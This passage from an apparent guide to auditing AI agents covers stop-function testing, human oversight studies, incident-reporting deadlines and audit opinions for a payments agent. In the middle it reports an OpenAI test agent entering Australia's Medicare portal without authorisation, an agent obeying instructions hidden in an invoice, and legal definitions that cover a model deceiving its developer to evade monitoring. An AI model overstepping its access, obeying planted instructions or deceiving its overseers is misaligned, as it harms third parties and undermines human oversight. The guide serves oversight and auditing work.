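The software may account for little of that delay. Suppose nobody reads the alert for nine minutes, a clerk spends five minutes looking for someone with the authority to stop the agent, and the stop itself takes one minute. Halving the stop time would save 30 seconds, or up to about 17,000 euros. Letting the clerk stop the agent without permission would save five minutes, or up to about 167,000 euros. The auditor should therefore measure $T$ and also time the whole sequence from the first fault.

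The formula for sizing the log sample can also show how much a series of successful tests proves. If the stop function works in all 300 independent trials, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence comes from:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.01$$

The result supports only the claim that the stop function fails less than about 1% of the time under the conditions the auditor tested. If the auditor ran 50 of the trials under each of the six conditions, the limit for any single condition would be about 6%.

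The trials also have to be independent. If the auditor runs all 300 in one afternoon on one server, they may all succeed because that server happens to be working properly.

Drills that involve staff are too disruptive to repeat hundreds of times, and four successful drills in a year would rule out only failure rates above about 53%. The auditor should therefore describe what happened in each drill and how long it took, rather than claim a failure rate.

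### Whether people notice errors

A clerk must notice that something is wrong before they can reject a wrong payment or stop the agent. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice errors, using 36 participants who each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed an automatic check in two, and code with a defect that the check didn't catch in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

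Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. An auditor would therefore learn little about the quality of the manufacturer's clerks' approvals by asking the clerks how confident they are in them.

Programming skill seemed to help, though the groups were small. The six self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

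A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups are small, and overall, participants caught about the same share of hidden defects before a visible failure as after one.

The design of the approval screen can matter too. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI-suggested figures for carbon emissions against tables in company reports. They accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. If the manufacturer's clerks can approve a payment with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the manufacturer should shorten the form before considering bonuses.

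Other experiments found that people gave in to wrong advice much less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 cases, or about 7%, while correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgment in 29. Under time pressure, they didn't give in more often, but their errors were larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared samples from the United States Military Academy and the general public. Participants switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, they rejected correct advice more often than they switched to wrong advice.

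These lower figures are consistent with the programming study, because the participants who produced them formed their own judgment before they saw the AI's. A clerk who receives a finished payment request usually hasn't formed one. For the riskiest payments, the manufacturer could ask the clerk to look up the supplier's account number and enter it before the screen shows the agent's version.

A clerk also needs to see more than the final request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone, and need to supervise it while it works. The approval screen should show whether the supplier's account number is new and who or what changed it, because a request to pay an account the agent has just added will match the supplier list.

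These findings don't justify removing people from the process. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents working with people performed better than fully autonomous ones. But the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and people's accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most experiments use artificial tasks. The auditor therefore has to test how many errors the manufacturer's clerks catch, rather than assume a rate of 39% or 93%.

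With management's consent, the auditor could add 40 doctored payment requests to the normal approval queue over two months. The bank would block any that the clerks approved. If the clerks reject 16 of them, the detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 55%. The auditor should also count false alarms (genuine payments that the clerks reject), as when testing an AI tool.

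The clerks should know that these tests happen, but not when. The doctored requests shouldn't all come soon after a real incident, when people may be unusually alert. Management should get only team-wide results, as with approval times.

### The precedent in algorithmic trading

Investment firms that use algorithms to trade already have to meet detailed rules on shutdown. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires them to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. Several of the regulation's rules would suit the payments agent with small changes.

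| Rule for trading firms | Version for the payments agent |
|---|---|
| Cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | Cancel every payment the bank has not yet made |
| Identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order | Give the agent its own credential at the bank |
| Disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person re-enables it | Stop the agent after, say, 20 payments to new accounts in an hour |
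| Generate alerts within five seconds of the event | Alert staff before the next payment can leave |
| Test contact procedures for out-of-hours emergencies | Hold a drill on a Saturday night |
| Test each year at twice the highest volume of the past six months | Test the stop function at 400 payments an hour |
| Shut down without creating disorderly trading conditions | Halt in a safe state |

Trading firms must also plan for missing staff, failed systems and unavailable suppliers, and review and test those plans every year. These scenarios closely resemble the absent operator and broken console in the shutdown test.

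The rules also include an annual validation. The firm's risk-management staff assess its algorithms, governance, emergency plans and legal compliance, then write a report. The internal audit team, if the firm has one, audits the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must correct any deficiencies. The validation is substantive, but it is not an independent audit because the firm carries it out itself.

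ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that a firm that buys its algorithm from a vendor remains fully responsible for complying with the rules. ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend or end the trading without the vendor's consent. A similar clause would be sensible in the manufacturer's contract with its provider. ESMA also considers it good practice to think about retesting when a firm changes its kill-switch logic.

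The briefing also covers a problem much like that of the 18,000-euro invoice, which the agent could split into two payments. ESMA expects limits to cover the total of a large order as well as the smaller orders an algorithm splits it into. Traders shouldn't be able to get round a firm limit by splitting an order or changing the limit themselves.

Such rules don't guarantee that every firm follows them well. After a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls on outgoing orders. They found in 2024 that most firms had them, but that practices often differed and were not always robust. An outside auditor might have found some of the weaknesses earlier, although the regulators didn't test that.

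In trading, kill functionality cancels pending orders but doesn't undo completed trades, just as stopping the payments agent doesn't bring back money it has already sent. The comparison has limits, because the payments agent can also change supplier records and send emails, and cancelling its payments wouldn't stop those actions.

Trading firms also have to monitor their algorithms in real time whenever they send orders, while the manufacturer's agent may run unwatched from Friday evening to Monday morning. The manufacturer could adopt the same rule and let the agent pay only when someone who can stop it is on duty. Some suppliers would then have to wait until Monday to be paid.

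## Checking that incidents are found and reported on time

After staff stop a faulty agent, someone still has to tell the people it affected. A supplier may not know that its money went to a fraudster, and the later the bank hears, the less likely it is to recover the payment. Several AI laws now set a reporting clock, a time limit that starts at a defined event such as learning of an incident. The auditor has to check that the company noticed its incidents, classified them correctly and reported them on time.

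### What counts as an incident

Illinois, New York and California require frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, to report "critical safety incidents". The Illinois Act and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* list the same four kinds:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
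- a catastrophic risk, as the laws define it, materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely follows the definitions in both other states, so California's definition is much the same. Only the last kind can happen before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under the first.

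The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "serious incident", for high-risk systems. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A hiring agent that rejected applicants because of their ethnicity could therefore cause a reportable incident without injuring anyone.

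If the payments agent sent 9,900 euros to a fraudster, none of these definitions would cover it, because the manufacturer isn't a frontier developer and its agent isn't high-risk. Data-protection law has its own reporting deadline, but that applies only if personal data leaks. The manufacturer needs its own written definition of an incident. It could include any payment to the wrong recipient, any payment above the limit without prior approval, any use of a permission the agent shouldn't have, and any failed attempt to stop the agent. Events should count even if the money is recovered, because the money from the next one might not be.

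### Four laws and their clocks

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Usual limit | Shorter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer, to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General | Learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | 24 hours after discovering an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, to a suitable authority |
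| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | As in Illinois |
| California's SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | Discovering the incident | 15 days | 24 hours for the same kind of risk |
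| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national market surveillance authority | Establishing a link between system and incident, or its reasonable likelihood; the limits themselves run from awareness | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The Illinois and New York entries follow the statutes, with New York's text taken from the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). California's code, in a copy published by CounselStack, puts the reporting duty on every frontier developer, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it as a duty for large developers. New York's fines for failing to report have the same maximums as Illinois's and apply only to large developers. A smaller company has the same 72-hour deadline but wouldn't face these fines for missing it.

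These laws cover very few companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as a large one.

The European Commission's notice *AI Act* (2025), which announced draft guidance and a reporting template, gave August 2026 as the starting date for the EU's incident-reporting rules in Article 73. Because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, the postponement of the high-risk rules should delay it in practice. The draft guidance clarifies what a "serious incident" is and how Article 73 fits with reporting duties under other EU laws, according to Latham & Watkins (2025).

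The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the period's length. Suppose a developer has good reason on a Monday to believe that an incident has occurred, but takes three weeks to confirm it. Illinois would require the report by that Thursday. In California, the developer could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when it confirmed it, making the report due 36 days after that Monday.

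A company might make a similar argument in New York, where either of two events can start the deadline, and claim that it can wait for its own formal determination. But the bill's sponsor reads the duty as applying whenever developers reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. An auditor should count from whichever event came first.

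Developers seldom need to wait until they are certain before reporting an incident. In Illinois and New York, the reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The developer may amend the report later.

### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and read non-public statistics. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI told the government on 10 September. It says the agent saw no personal health records.

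Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, that OpenAI had recorded the access internally by 12 August. The table below applies each law's reporting time limit to the case, counting from that day, without implying that any of the laws covered it.

| Length of the clock | Notice due | Days late on 10 September |
|---|---|---|
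| 24 hours (the three states, imminent risk to life) | 13 August | 28 |
| 2 days (EU, the most urgent cases) | 14 August | 27 |
| 72 hours (Illinois and New York) | 15 August | 26 |
| 10 days (EU, a death) | 22 August | 19 |
| 15 days (California, and the EU's usual limit) | 27 August | 14 |

The Illinois and New York laws were not yet in force. California's was, but nothing in the public account suggests death, injury or damage on the scale its definition requires. Article 73 covers high-risk systems in the EU. A developer could have met any of the American deadlines without telling the organisation whose system the agent entered, because the reporting clauses require a report to a state agency, not to that organisation.

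Whether a report is on time can depend on the exact date of discovery. If OpenAI had first learned of the access on 31 August, its email on 10 September would have met a 15-day limit with five days to spare. An auditor therefore needs a document like the one from 12 August, because "discovered in August" is too vague.

The email came 84 days after the access. OpenAI apparently took up to 55 days to notice what its agent had done and at least 29 more to tell the government. All four deadlines start only when the company knows something about the incident, so a company that never looks for incidents would rarely miss a deadline. In this case, a strict deadline would have shortened only the second period.

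Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. In testimony quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first but had since learned to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Monitoring by the victim, even a government agency, therefore can't be relied on to reveal an agent's mistakes.

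There were also delays after the notice arrived. OpenAI had sent it to a generic inbox, and Kwon told the inquiry that staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. Officials saw the email the next day, but the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, according to Information Age.

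By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had added real-time monitoring of models in training, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. Kwon said this let the company alert New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. This is one incident, described by the company responsible for it, but it suggests that most of the 84 days were avoidable.

### Looking outside the incident register

Most companies keep a register of incidents, and an auditor who reads only that will find the incidents the company already recognised. The auditor of the payments agent should start with records that other people created for other reasons:

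1. **Collect the signals.** Ask the bank for every reversed, recalled or returned payment, the accounts department for supplier complaints and refunds of double payments, the IT department for security tickets, and the provider for every fault notice it sent. Search for events without a ticket too, such as a chat message asking why the agent paid twice.
2. **Group them into events.** One misdirected payment may produce a complaint, a recall and a ticket.
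3. **Apply the written definition.** Decide whether each event was an incident before looking at how the company classified it.
4. **Compare the result with the register.** List the incidents that nobody classified, and those that somebody classified as something milder.
5. **Date the knowledge.** For each incident, find out when somebody first knew enough.
6. **Recompute the deadline.** Count from that moment and compare the result with the time on the notice that the company sent.

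Suppose the auditor finds 180 signals from 140 events. Most of the events are harmless, such as a supplier closing its old account. Twenty meet the manufacturer's definition of an incident, but only nine of those are in the register. The register also contains five incidents that left no outside signal, so it has 14 entries, and 25 incidents are known altogether.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many incidents nobody found. The register caught nine of the 20 incidents that the outside signals revealed, or 45%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its 14 entries point to a total of about 31:

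$$\hat{N} = \frac{14 \times 20}{9} \approx 31$$

About six incidents would then be missing from both sources. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. The method assumes that the two sources are independent, which is doubtful here because staff often add an incident to the register in response to a supplier's complaint. This makes the overlap larger than chance would produce, so the true total is probably above 31. The auditor should use the estimate to decide whether to search further, but leave it out of the audit opinion.

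Searching old records can be expensive. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and that its own models were doing part of the work. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Anthropic testified that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar intrusion into Australian government sites. The manufacturer's records are tiny by comparison, and one person could probably sort 180 signals in a week.

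### When somebody knew enough

Companies prefer to count the reporting deadline from the meeting where they declared an incident, because the time before it then looks like investigation. The auditor should use emails, tickets and chat messages to reconstruct what happened in the days before that meeting.

Assume that the manufacturer's insurance policy requires notice within 72 hours of reasonable belief, the standard that Illinois uses.

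| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 09:10 | A supplier asks why it hasn't received its money |
| Tuesday, 15:40 | A clerk sees that the agent changed the account number and that the supplier never asked for this |
| Thursday, 11:00 | The clerk's manager hears about it |
| Monday, 10:00 | A committee declares an incident |
| Wednesday, 16:00 | The manufacturer tells its insurer |

The notice was due on Thursday morning if the deadline ran from the committee's decision, and it arrived 18 hours early. If the deadline ran from the clerk's finding, the notice was due the previous Friday at 15:40 and arrived five days late. The deadline probably shouldn't run from the supplier's first question, because late payments have many innocent causes. It should run from the clerk's finding, because a reasonable person who had seen it would have believed that money had gone astray.

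The Illinois Act counts its reporting deadline from when the "frontier developer" learns the facts, but the Act's definitions and reporting clause don't settle whether a junior employee's knowledge counts as the company's. A company could argue that it knew nothing until a manager did. Accepting that argument would reward the company for keeping managers uninformed, so the auditor should use the date the employee learned the facts, show the manager's date next to it and explain the difference. The insurance contract could prevent the argument by naming the roles whose knowledge counts, including clerks who approve payments.

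Time zones can also move a deadline. The agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June in the United States, when it was already 19 June in Canberra. Canberra is 17 hours ahead of San Francisco at that time of year, which is nearly a quarter of a 72-hour limit. The Illinois reporting clause does not extend the limit for weekends, so 72 hours that start on Friday afternoon end on Monday afternoon.

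### A planted incident

Past incidents show only how the company handled events that somebody noticed. The auditor can also plant an incident, with the agreement of a director and the bank, to see how the company handles one it doesn't expect. The shutdown drills described earlier begin with an alarm, but in this test the staff have to raise the alarm themselves.

For example, the auditor could have the agent send one euro to an account that the auditor controls, under the name of a real supplier who has agreed to help. Two days later the supplier asks about a missing payment. The auditor records four times: when the money left, when an employee knew enough, when the person responsible for reporting heard about it, and when the notice was ready to send. These give three intervals:

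$$T_{\text{detect}} = t_{\text{knew}} - t_{\text{event}}, \quad T_{\text{escalate}} = t_{\text{told}} - t_{\text{knew}}, \quad T_{\text{report}} = t_{\text{ready}} - t_{\text{told}}$$

The insurer's 72-hour deadline covers the second and third intervals together, so if the clerk takes 50 hours to reach the right manager, the manager has 22 hours left to write the notice. The first interval has no legal limit, so the manufacturer should set its own, perhaps one working day for a payment to an account that the agent has just changed.

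Different drills should start from different signals. In one, the bank returns a payment. In another, the provider sends a fault warning to the address in its contract, and the auditor checks whether anyone reads it. This would reveal an unmonitored mailbox before a real warning was sent there. At least one drill should start late on a Friday.

The director who knows about the drill should stop the notice just before it goes out, so that the insurer doesn't open a real claim. An employee who reports a drill promptly should hear that they did well, even if the report disrupted someone's work.

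### Reporting too little and too much

Companies have reasons to underreport incidents. A report can attract an investigation or drive away customers, and outsiders often have no way of learning that an incident took place. Deadlines can also discourage reporting, because a manager who finds an incident after the deadline may keep quiet to avoid revealing that the company was late. The auditor should therefore treat a late report much more leniently than a concealed incident.

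Confidentiality removes some of developers' fear of reporting incidents. Reports to Illinois and New York are exempt from the states' freedom-of-information laws, and the public will see only anonymised totals, starting in January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. A journalist who hears about an incident will therefore struggle to find out whether the developer reported it, but an auditor with access to the company's files can check.

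Companies can also report too much. If the manufacturer sent its insurer all 140 events, only one in seven would be an incident, and the insurer might stop reading carefully. A company could hide one embarrassing event among a hundred trivial ones. Kwon promised the inquiry that OpenAI would in future notify affected parties even before it understood what had happened. That is the right rule when an agent has entered somebody else's system, but applying it to every late payment would produce too many trivial reports.

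The manufacturer could report serious incidents in separate notices and minor ones in a monthly list. The auditor would then check a sample of the list for serious incidents, and a sample of the notices to see whether those incidents were serious enough to report separately.

### When each company sees half of an incident

The provider may know that a certain version of its software sometimes obeys instructions hidden in an invoice. The manufacturer may know that one payment went to a strange account. If the provider doesn't know that anyone was harmed, and the manufacturer doesn't know what caused its loss, each may decide that it has nothing to report.

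The three state laws cover only the developer's side. They also exclude from "catastrophic risk" any harm that a model causes together with other software, unless the model materially contributed to it. A developer that sees only the calls to its model often can't tell whether the model contributed materially.

The AI Act links deployers and providers more closely, though only for high-risk systems. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and the time limits in Article 73 can run from when the deployer becomes aware of it. A deployer that is slow to inform the provider could therefore use up much of the provider's 15 days. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) notes that the Commission intends its draft guidance to help deployers as well as providers.

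The manufacturer can get a similar arrangement by contract. Each company would tell the other within 24 hours of any event that might involve the other's systems, even if the event doesn't meet its own definition of an incident, and both would use the same reference number. The auditor can check how many of the 25 known incidents were reported to the provider, and how quickly. It can also check whether the manufacturer searched past payments for signs of a fault when the provider warned its customers about one.

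Third parties such as Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, have no contract with either company, so their protection depends on whoever notices an incident first. The manufacturer's written procedure should therefore name the person who informs affected third parties, and that person should telephone as well as write to a general address.

### When the auditor finds an incident first

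Suppose the auditor discovers in March that the agent paid a fraudster 9,500 euros in November and that nobody reported it. If the fraud could still be going on, the auditor should call the person who can stop the agent before doing anything else. After that:

1. **Put the finding in writing the same day.** Send it to the manager responsible and to a board member who doesn't run the finance department. From then on, the manufacturer can't claim that it didn't know.
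2. **Let the manufacturer report.** The auditor shouldn't draft the notice, because that would mean auditing their own work later.
3. **Look for the cause.** If a clerk knew in November and told nobody, check other cases that the same team handled. If nobody knew, the weakness lies in detection.
4. **Check what went out.** Compare the notice with the evidence, including the date on which the manufacturer claims to have learned of the fraud.

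If a company refuses to report an incident, the law may give its auditor little support. All four laws put the duty to report on the developer or provider. Only the Illinois law requires a yearly independent audit, and its audit clause doesn't require the auditor to alert the state. The auditor describes material deviations in a report to the developer, and the audit may not cover incident reporting at all.

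An auditor in Illinois could report an incident through the channel that the state must set up for members of the public. But the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill also lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on auditors, and its audit clause makes no exception for reporting an incident. The bill's whistleblower section protects employees who are responsible for incident risks and doesn't mention outside auditors. A careful lawyer would probably advise the auditor to get the developer's consent first, but that won't help much if the developer wants to hide the incident.

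Other laws may apply because of the auditor's profession. In the EU, anti-money-laundering rules generally require accountants and auditors to report suspected proceeds of crime to the authorities, and may then forbid them to tell the client about the report. An accounting firm that suspects someone inside the manufacturer of the fraud should therefore take legal advice before sending the letter in step 1.

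American securities law offers a model for a clearer duty. Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, if a listed company's financial auditor finds a material illegal act and management doesn't deal with it, the auditor must report to the board. The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission, and if it doesn't, the auditor must notify the Commission instead.

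A law on agent audits could copy this sequence for incidents that the company had a duty to report. One drawback is that staff might be less open with an auditor who can go to the authorities, but the auditor's best evidence comes from the bank and the suppliers. Until such a law exists, the manufacturer's insurer could require the same sequence in its policy, with the insurer taking the Commission's place.

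## Writing, filing and publishing the audit report

When testing ends, the auditor of the payments agent has a list of what went wrong during the year. The manufacturer's bank wants an answer to a simpler question, such as whether it can safely keep the 10,000-euro limit. The auditor has to turn the list into an opinion, and the manufacturer has to get the report to the people who need it.

### From findings to an opinion

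A finding compares what happened with a criterion, as in "The log must contain every payment, and 60 are missing." "Logging is weak" is not a finding, because readers can't tell how much logging would have been enough.

A gap is material if it could change what a reader decides to do. The auditor needs to set a materiality threshold before testing starts, because an auditor who had already found 60 missing payments might be tempted to set it at 100. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of the largest online platforms and search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), requires auditors to state a materiality threshold in numbers or words. The threshold applies to deviations "individually or aggregated", so several small gaps can be material together.

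The auditor also has to judge severity, meaning how much harm a weakness could cause. AS 2201, the American standard on financial controls, measures severity by the errors a weak control could let through, even if none has happened. The failure of a stop function in a drill can therefore be a severe finding even if nobody lost money.

Under ISAE 3000, the opinion depends on whether the auditor found a material problem or lacked evidence, and on whether the effect is limited or pervasive. An effect is pervasive if it undermines so much of the subject that readers can't rely on the rest.

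| | Limited effect | Pervasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows a material problem | Qualified opinion: the controls worked, except for this problem | Adverse opinion: the controls did not work |
| The auditor lacks evidence on a material point | Qualified opinion: the controls worked, except that the auditor can't judge this point | Withheld opinion, which accountants call a disclaimer |

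The opinion is clean if the auditor has enough evidence and found no material problem.

### Three findings on the payments agent

Suppose the auditor examines the whole of 2028 and ends up with three findings.

| Finding | Criterion and threshold | What the auditor found | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlogged payments | The log contains every payment; up to 30 gaps a year are tolerable if someone can explain them | 60 payments missing from the night of Saturday, 14 October, without an explanation | Not met |
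| Slow shutdown | The last outside action comes within 90 seconds of the stop command; no tolerance | 240 seconds in a weekend drill; 70 seconds after a repair on 13 November | Not met until the repair |
| Late incident notice | The insurer hears within 72 hours of reasonable belief; one late notice a year is tolerable if the insurer still pays | One notice out of eight, five days late | Met, with a comment |

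The 60 unlogged payments are only 0.1% of the year's total, and the bank's records show that all of them went to genuine suppliers. But someone switched logging off through a shared administrator account, so nobody can establish who did it or why. Four of the payments were above 10,000 euros, and their approval times would have been recorded only in the missing log entries, so the auditor can't confirm that staff approved them. Because the gap affects only one night, a qualified opinion seems appropriate.

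**Slow shutdown.** At its peak rate, the agent could make 13 payments in 240 seconds and send out up to 130,000 euros, but the manufacturer had accepted a loss of only 50,000 euros. The finding stays in the audit opinion after the repair because the opinion covers the whole year. The European Commission's rules likewise require auditors to document non-compliance that lasted for only part of the audit period.

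The manufacturer sent one incident notice late because it counted the 72 hours from its committee's decision instead of from the clerk's discovery. The other seven notices were on time by either method, and the insurer paid. The auditor should still recommend changing the procedure, because the same mistake could delay notice of a more expensive incident. If the deadline came from a statute, the threshold should be zero.

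The auditor must then consider the findings together. Logging failed on a Saturday night, and the slow drill also took place at a weekend. If a fraudster had taken over the agent on 14 October, staff would have needed four minutes to stop it, and the log would not have recorded the payments. The two weaknesses together are worse than either alone, but most of the year's evidence is still sound.

A qualified opinion might read: "The controls over the payments agent operated effectively throughout 2028, except that the log omitted 60 payments on 14 October, we could not confirm that four of them were approved, and before 13 November staff could not reliably stop the agent within 90 seconds." The bank can act on this, perhaps by keeping the limit but requiring someone to be on duty at weekends.

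The auditor would give an adverse opinion if staff had approved large payments late throughout the year. The auditor would withhold an opinion if the provider had refused to supply the log and nothing else could replace it.

The same findings can also lead to a harsher label under other rules. The European Commission allows a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" conclusion on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Under AS 2201, one material weakness at the year's end also leads to an adverse opinion. Differences between two agents' overall opinions may therefore reflect the auditors' standards more than the agents themselves.

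### What Illinois requires in the report

The Illinois law doesn't use a scale of opinions. According to the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor's report on a large AI developer must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frontier AI frameworks;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improvement;
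- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff responsibility and the power to use it;
- the audit team's names and its conflict-of-interest disclosures;
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material". Suppose a developer promised to assess six models before using them internally and skipped one. One auditor might find that the developer substantially complied but had a material deviation, while another might find that it did not substantially comply. An auditor could reduce this problem by stating a materiality threshold in the report's methods section.

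The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. By the same deadline, it must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

The statute sets no date for finishing the audit. It requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor from 1 January 2028 but doesn't define the period the audit must cover. A developer could hire its first auditor in December 2028, argue about drafts until the following autumn and still meet the requirement to publish within 30 days of receiving the final report. The contract with the auditor should set a completion date, and the state could help by starting the 30-day period when the developer receives a complete draft.

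Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The Act doesn't explain how state officials would obtain an unredacted audit report. The two state bodies may ask to see the auditor's report, but the developer may give them a redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. The Attorney General might have to open an investigation to read the redacted passages.

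The developer must keep the full report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed", plus five years. Levi and colleagues take "a frontier model" to mean the model in question. Read literally, the phrase could cover any frontier model, so a developer that always had one deployed could never delete an old report.

The Act's civil penalties, which can reach $3 million for a repeat violation, apply if a developer:

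- has no audit;
- fails to publish or file a compliant document;
- makes a prohibited false statement;
- fails to report a safety incident;
- breaks its own framework.

The penalty clause doesn't mention failing to keep the report.

### Deadlines in the EU and California

The DSA gives companies more time to publish but requires them to respond to the findings. A platform must send its audit report to the Commission and a national authority, and publish it within three months of receiving it, according to EU Reporter. If the opinion isn't positive, the platform has one month from receiving the recommendations to adopt an "audit implementation report". Under Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, this report must describe the measures the company will take, or justify rejecting a recommendation and describe any alternative measures. Readers can then compare the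 auditor's findings with the company's answer. Illinois requires recommendations but doesn't require the company to respond to them.

The EU rules also require each audit period to start immediately after the previous one ends. The second audit of the social network X covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, according to the audit report from X (2025). The auditor adopted that report on 1 September, according to the implementation report from X (2025). It became public in late November, almost five months after the audit period ended.

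California's cybersecurity-audit regulations, which took effect in January 2026 under the state's consumer privacy law, have fixed completion dates. They apply to businesses whose handling of personal information poses a significant risk to consumers' security. The first deadline depends on the size of the business:

- 1 April 2028 if its revenue in 2026 was more than $100 million;
- 1 April 2029 if its revenue in 2027 was between $50 million and $100 million;
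- 1 April 2030 if its revenue in 2028 was less than $50 million.

Each of these California audits covers the previous calendar year and must be completed by a set date. The business doesn't have to publish the report or file it with the state. Instead, it files a certification, signed by a senior manager, that it completed the audit. It may use its own internal auditor if that person is sufficiently independent. Illinois, by contrast, requires publication but sets no completion date. A law on agent audits could combine California's completion date with the public response required by the DSA.

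### A calendar for the 2028 audit

The calendar below assumes that the manufacturer receives its report on 1 March 2029. None of the legal deadlines applies to the manufacturer. The calendar uses the Illinois, DSA and California dates as illustrations.

| Date | Step | Origin of the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 31 December 2028 | Audit period | Contract with the auditor |
| 1 March 2029 | The manufacturer receives the signed report | Contract with the auditor |
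| 31 March 2029 | Publish a summary and a redacted report, and file the redacted report | Illinois: 30 days after receipt |
| 1 April 2029 | Adopt a written response to the recommendations | DSA: one month after receipt |
| 1 April 2029 | Last day to complete and certify the audit | California: fixed date |
| 1 June 2029 | Last day to publish the report and the response | DSA: three months after receipt |

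The auditor has only two months after the year ends to sign the report, about as long as X's auditor had, so most of the work must be done during 2028. The auditor could match payments with the log every quarter, hold the drills in spring and autumn, and leave only December's payments and the final review for the new year.

The deadline, 31 March 2029, is the Saturday before Easter. Illinois's general rules for counting days may move it to the next working day, but relying on this would leave the manufacturer no time to correct a faulty filing, so it should plan to finish by Thursday, 29 March.

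The company could also publish everything on that date, including its response. The DSA's extra two months help mainly when a company needs time to fix a weakness before the public reads about it.

### What the first DSA audits concluded

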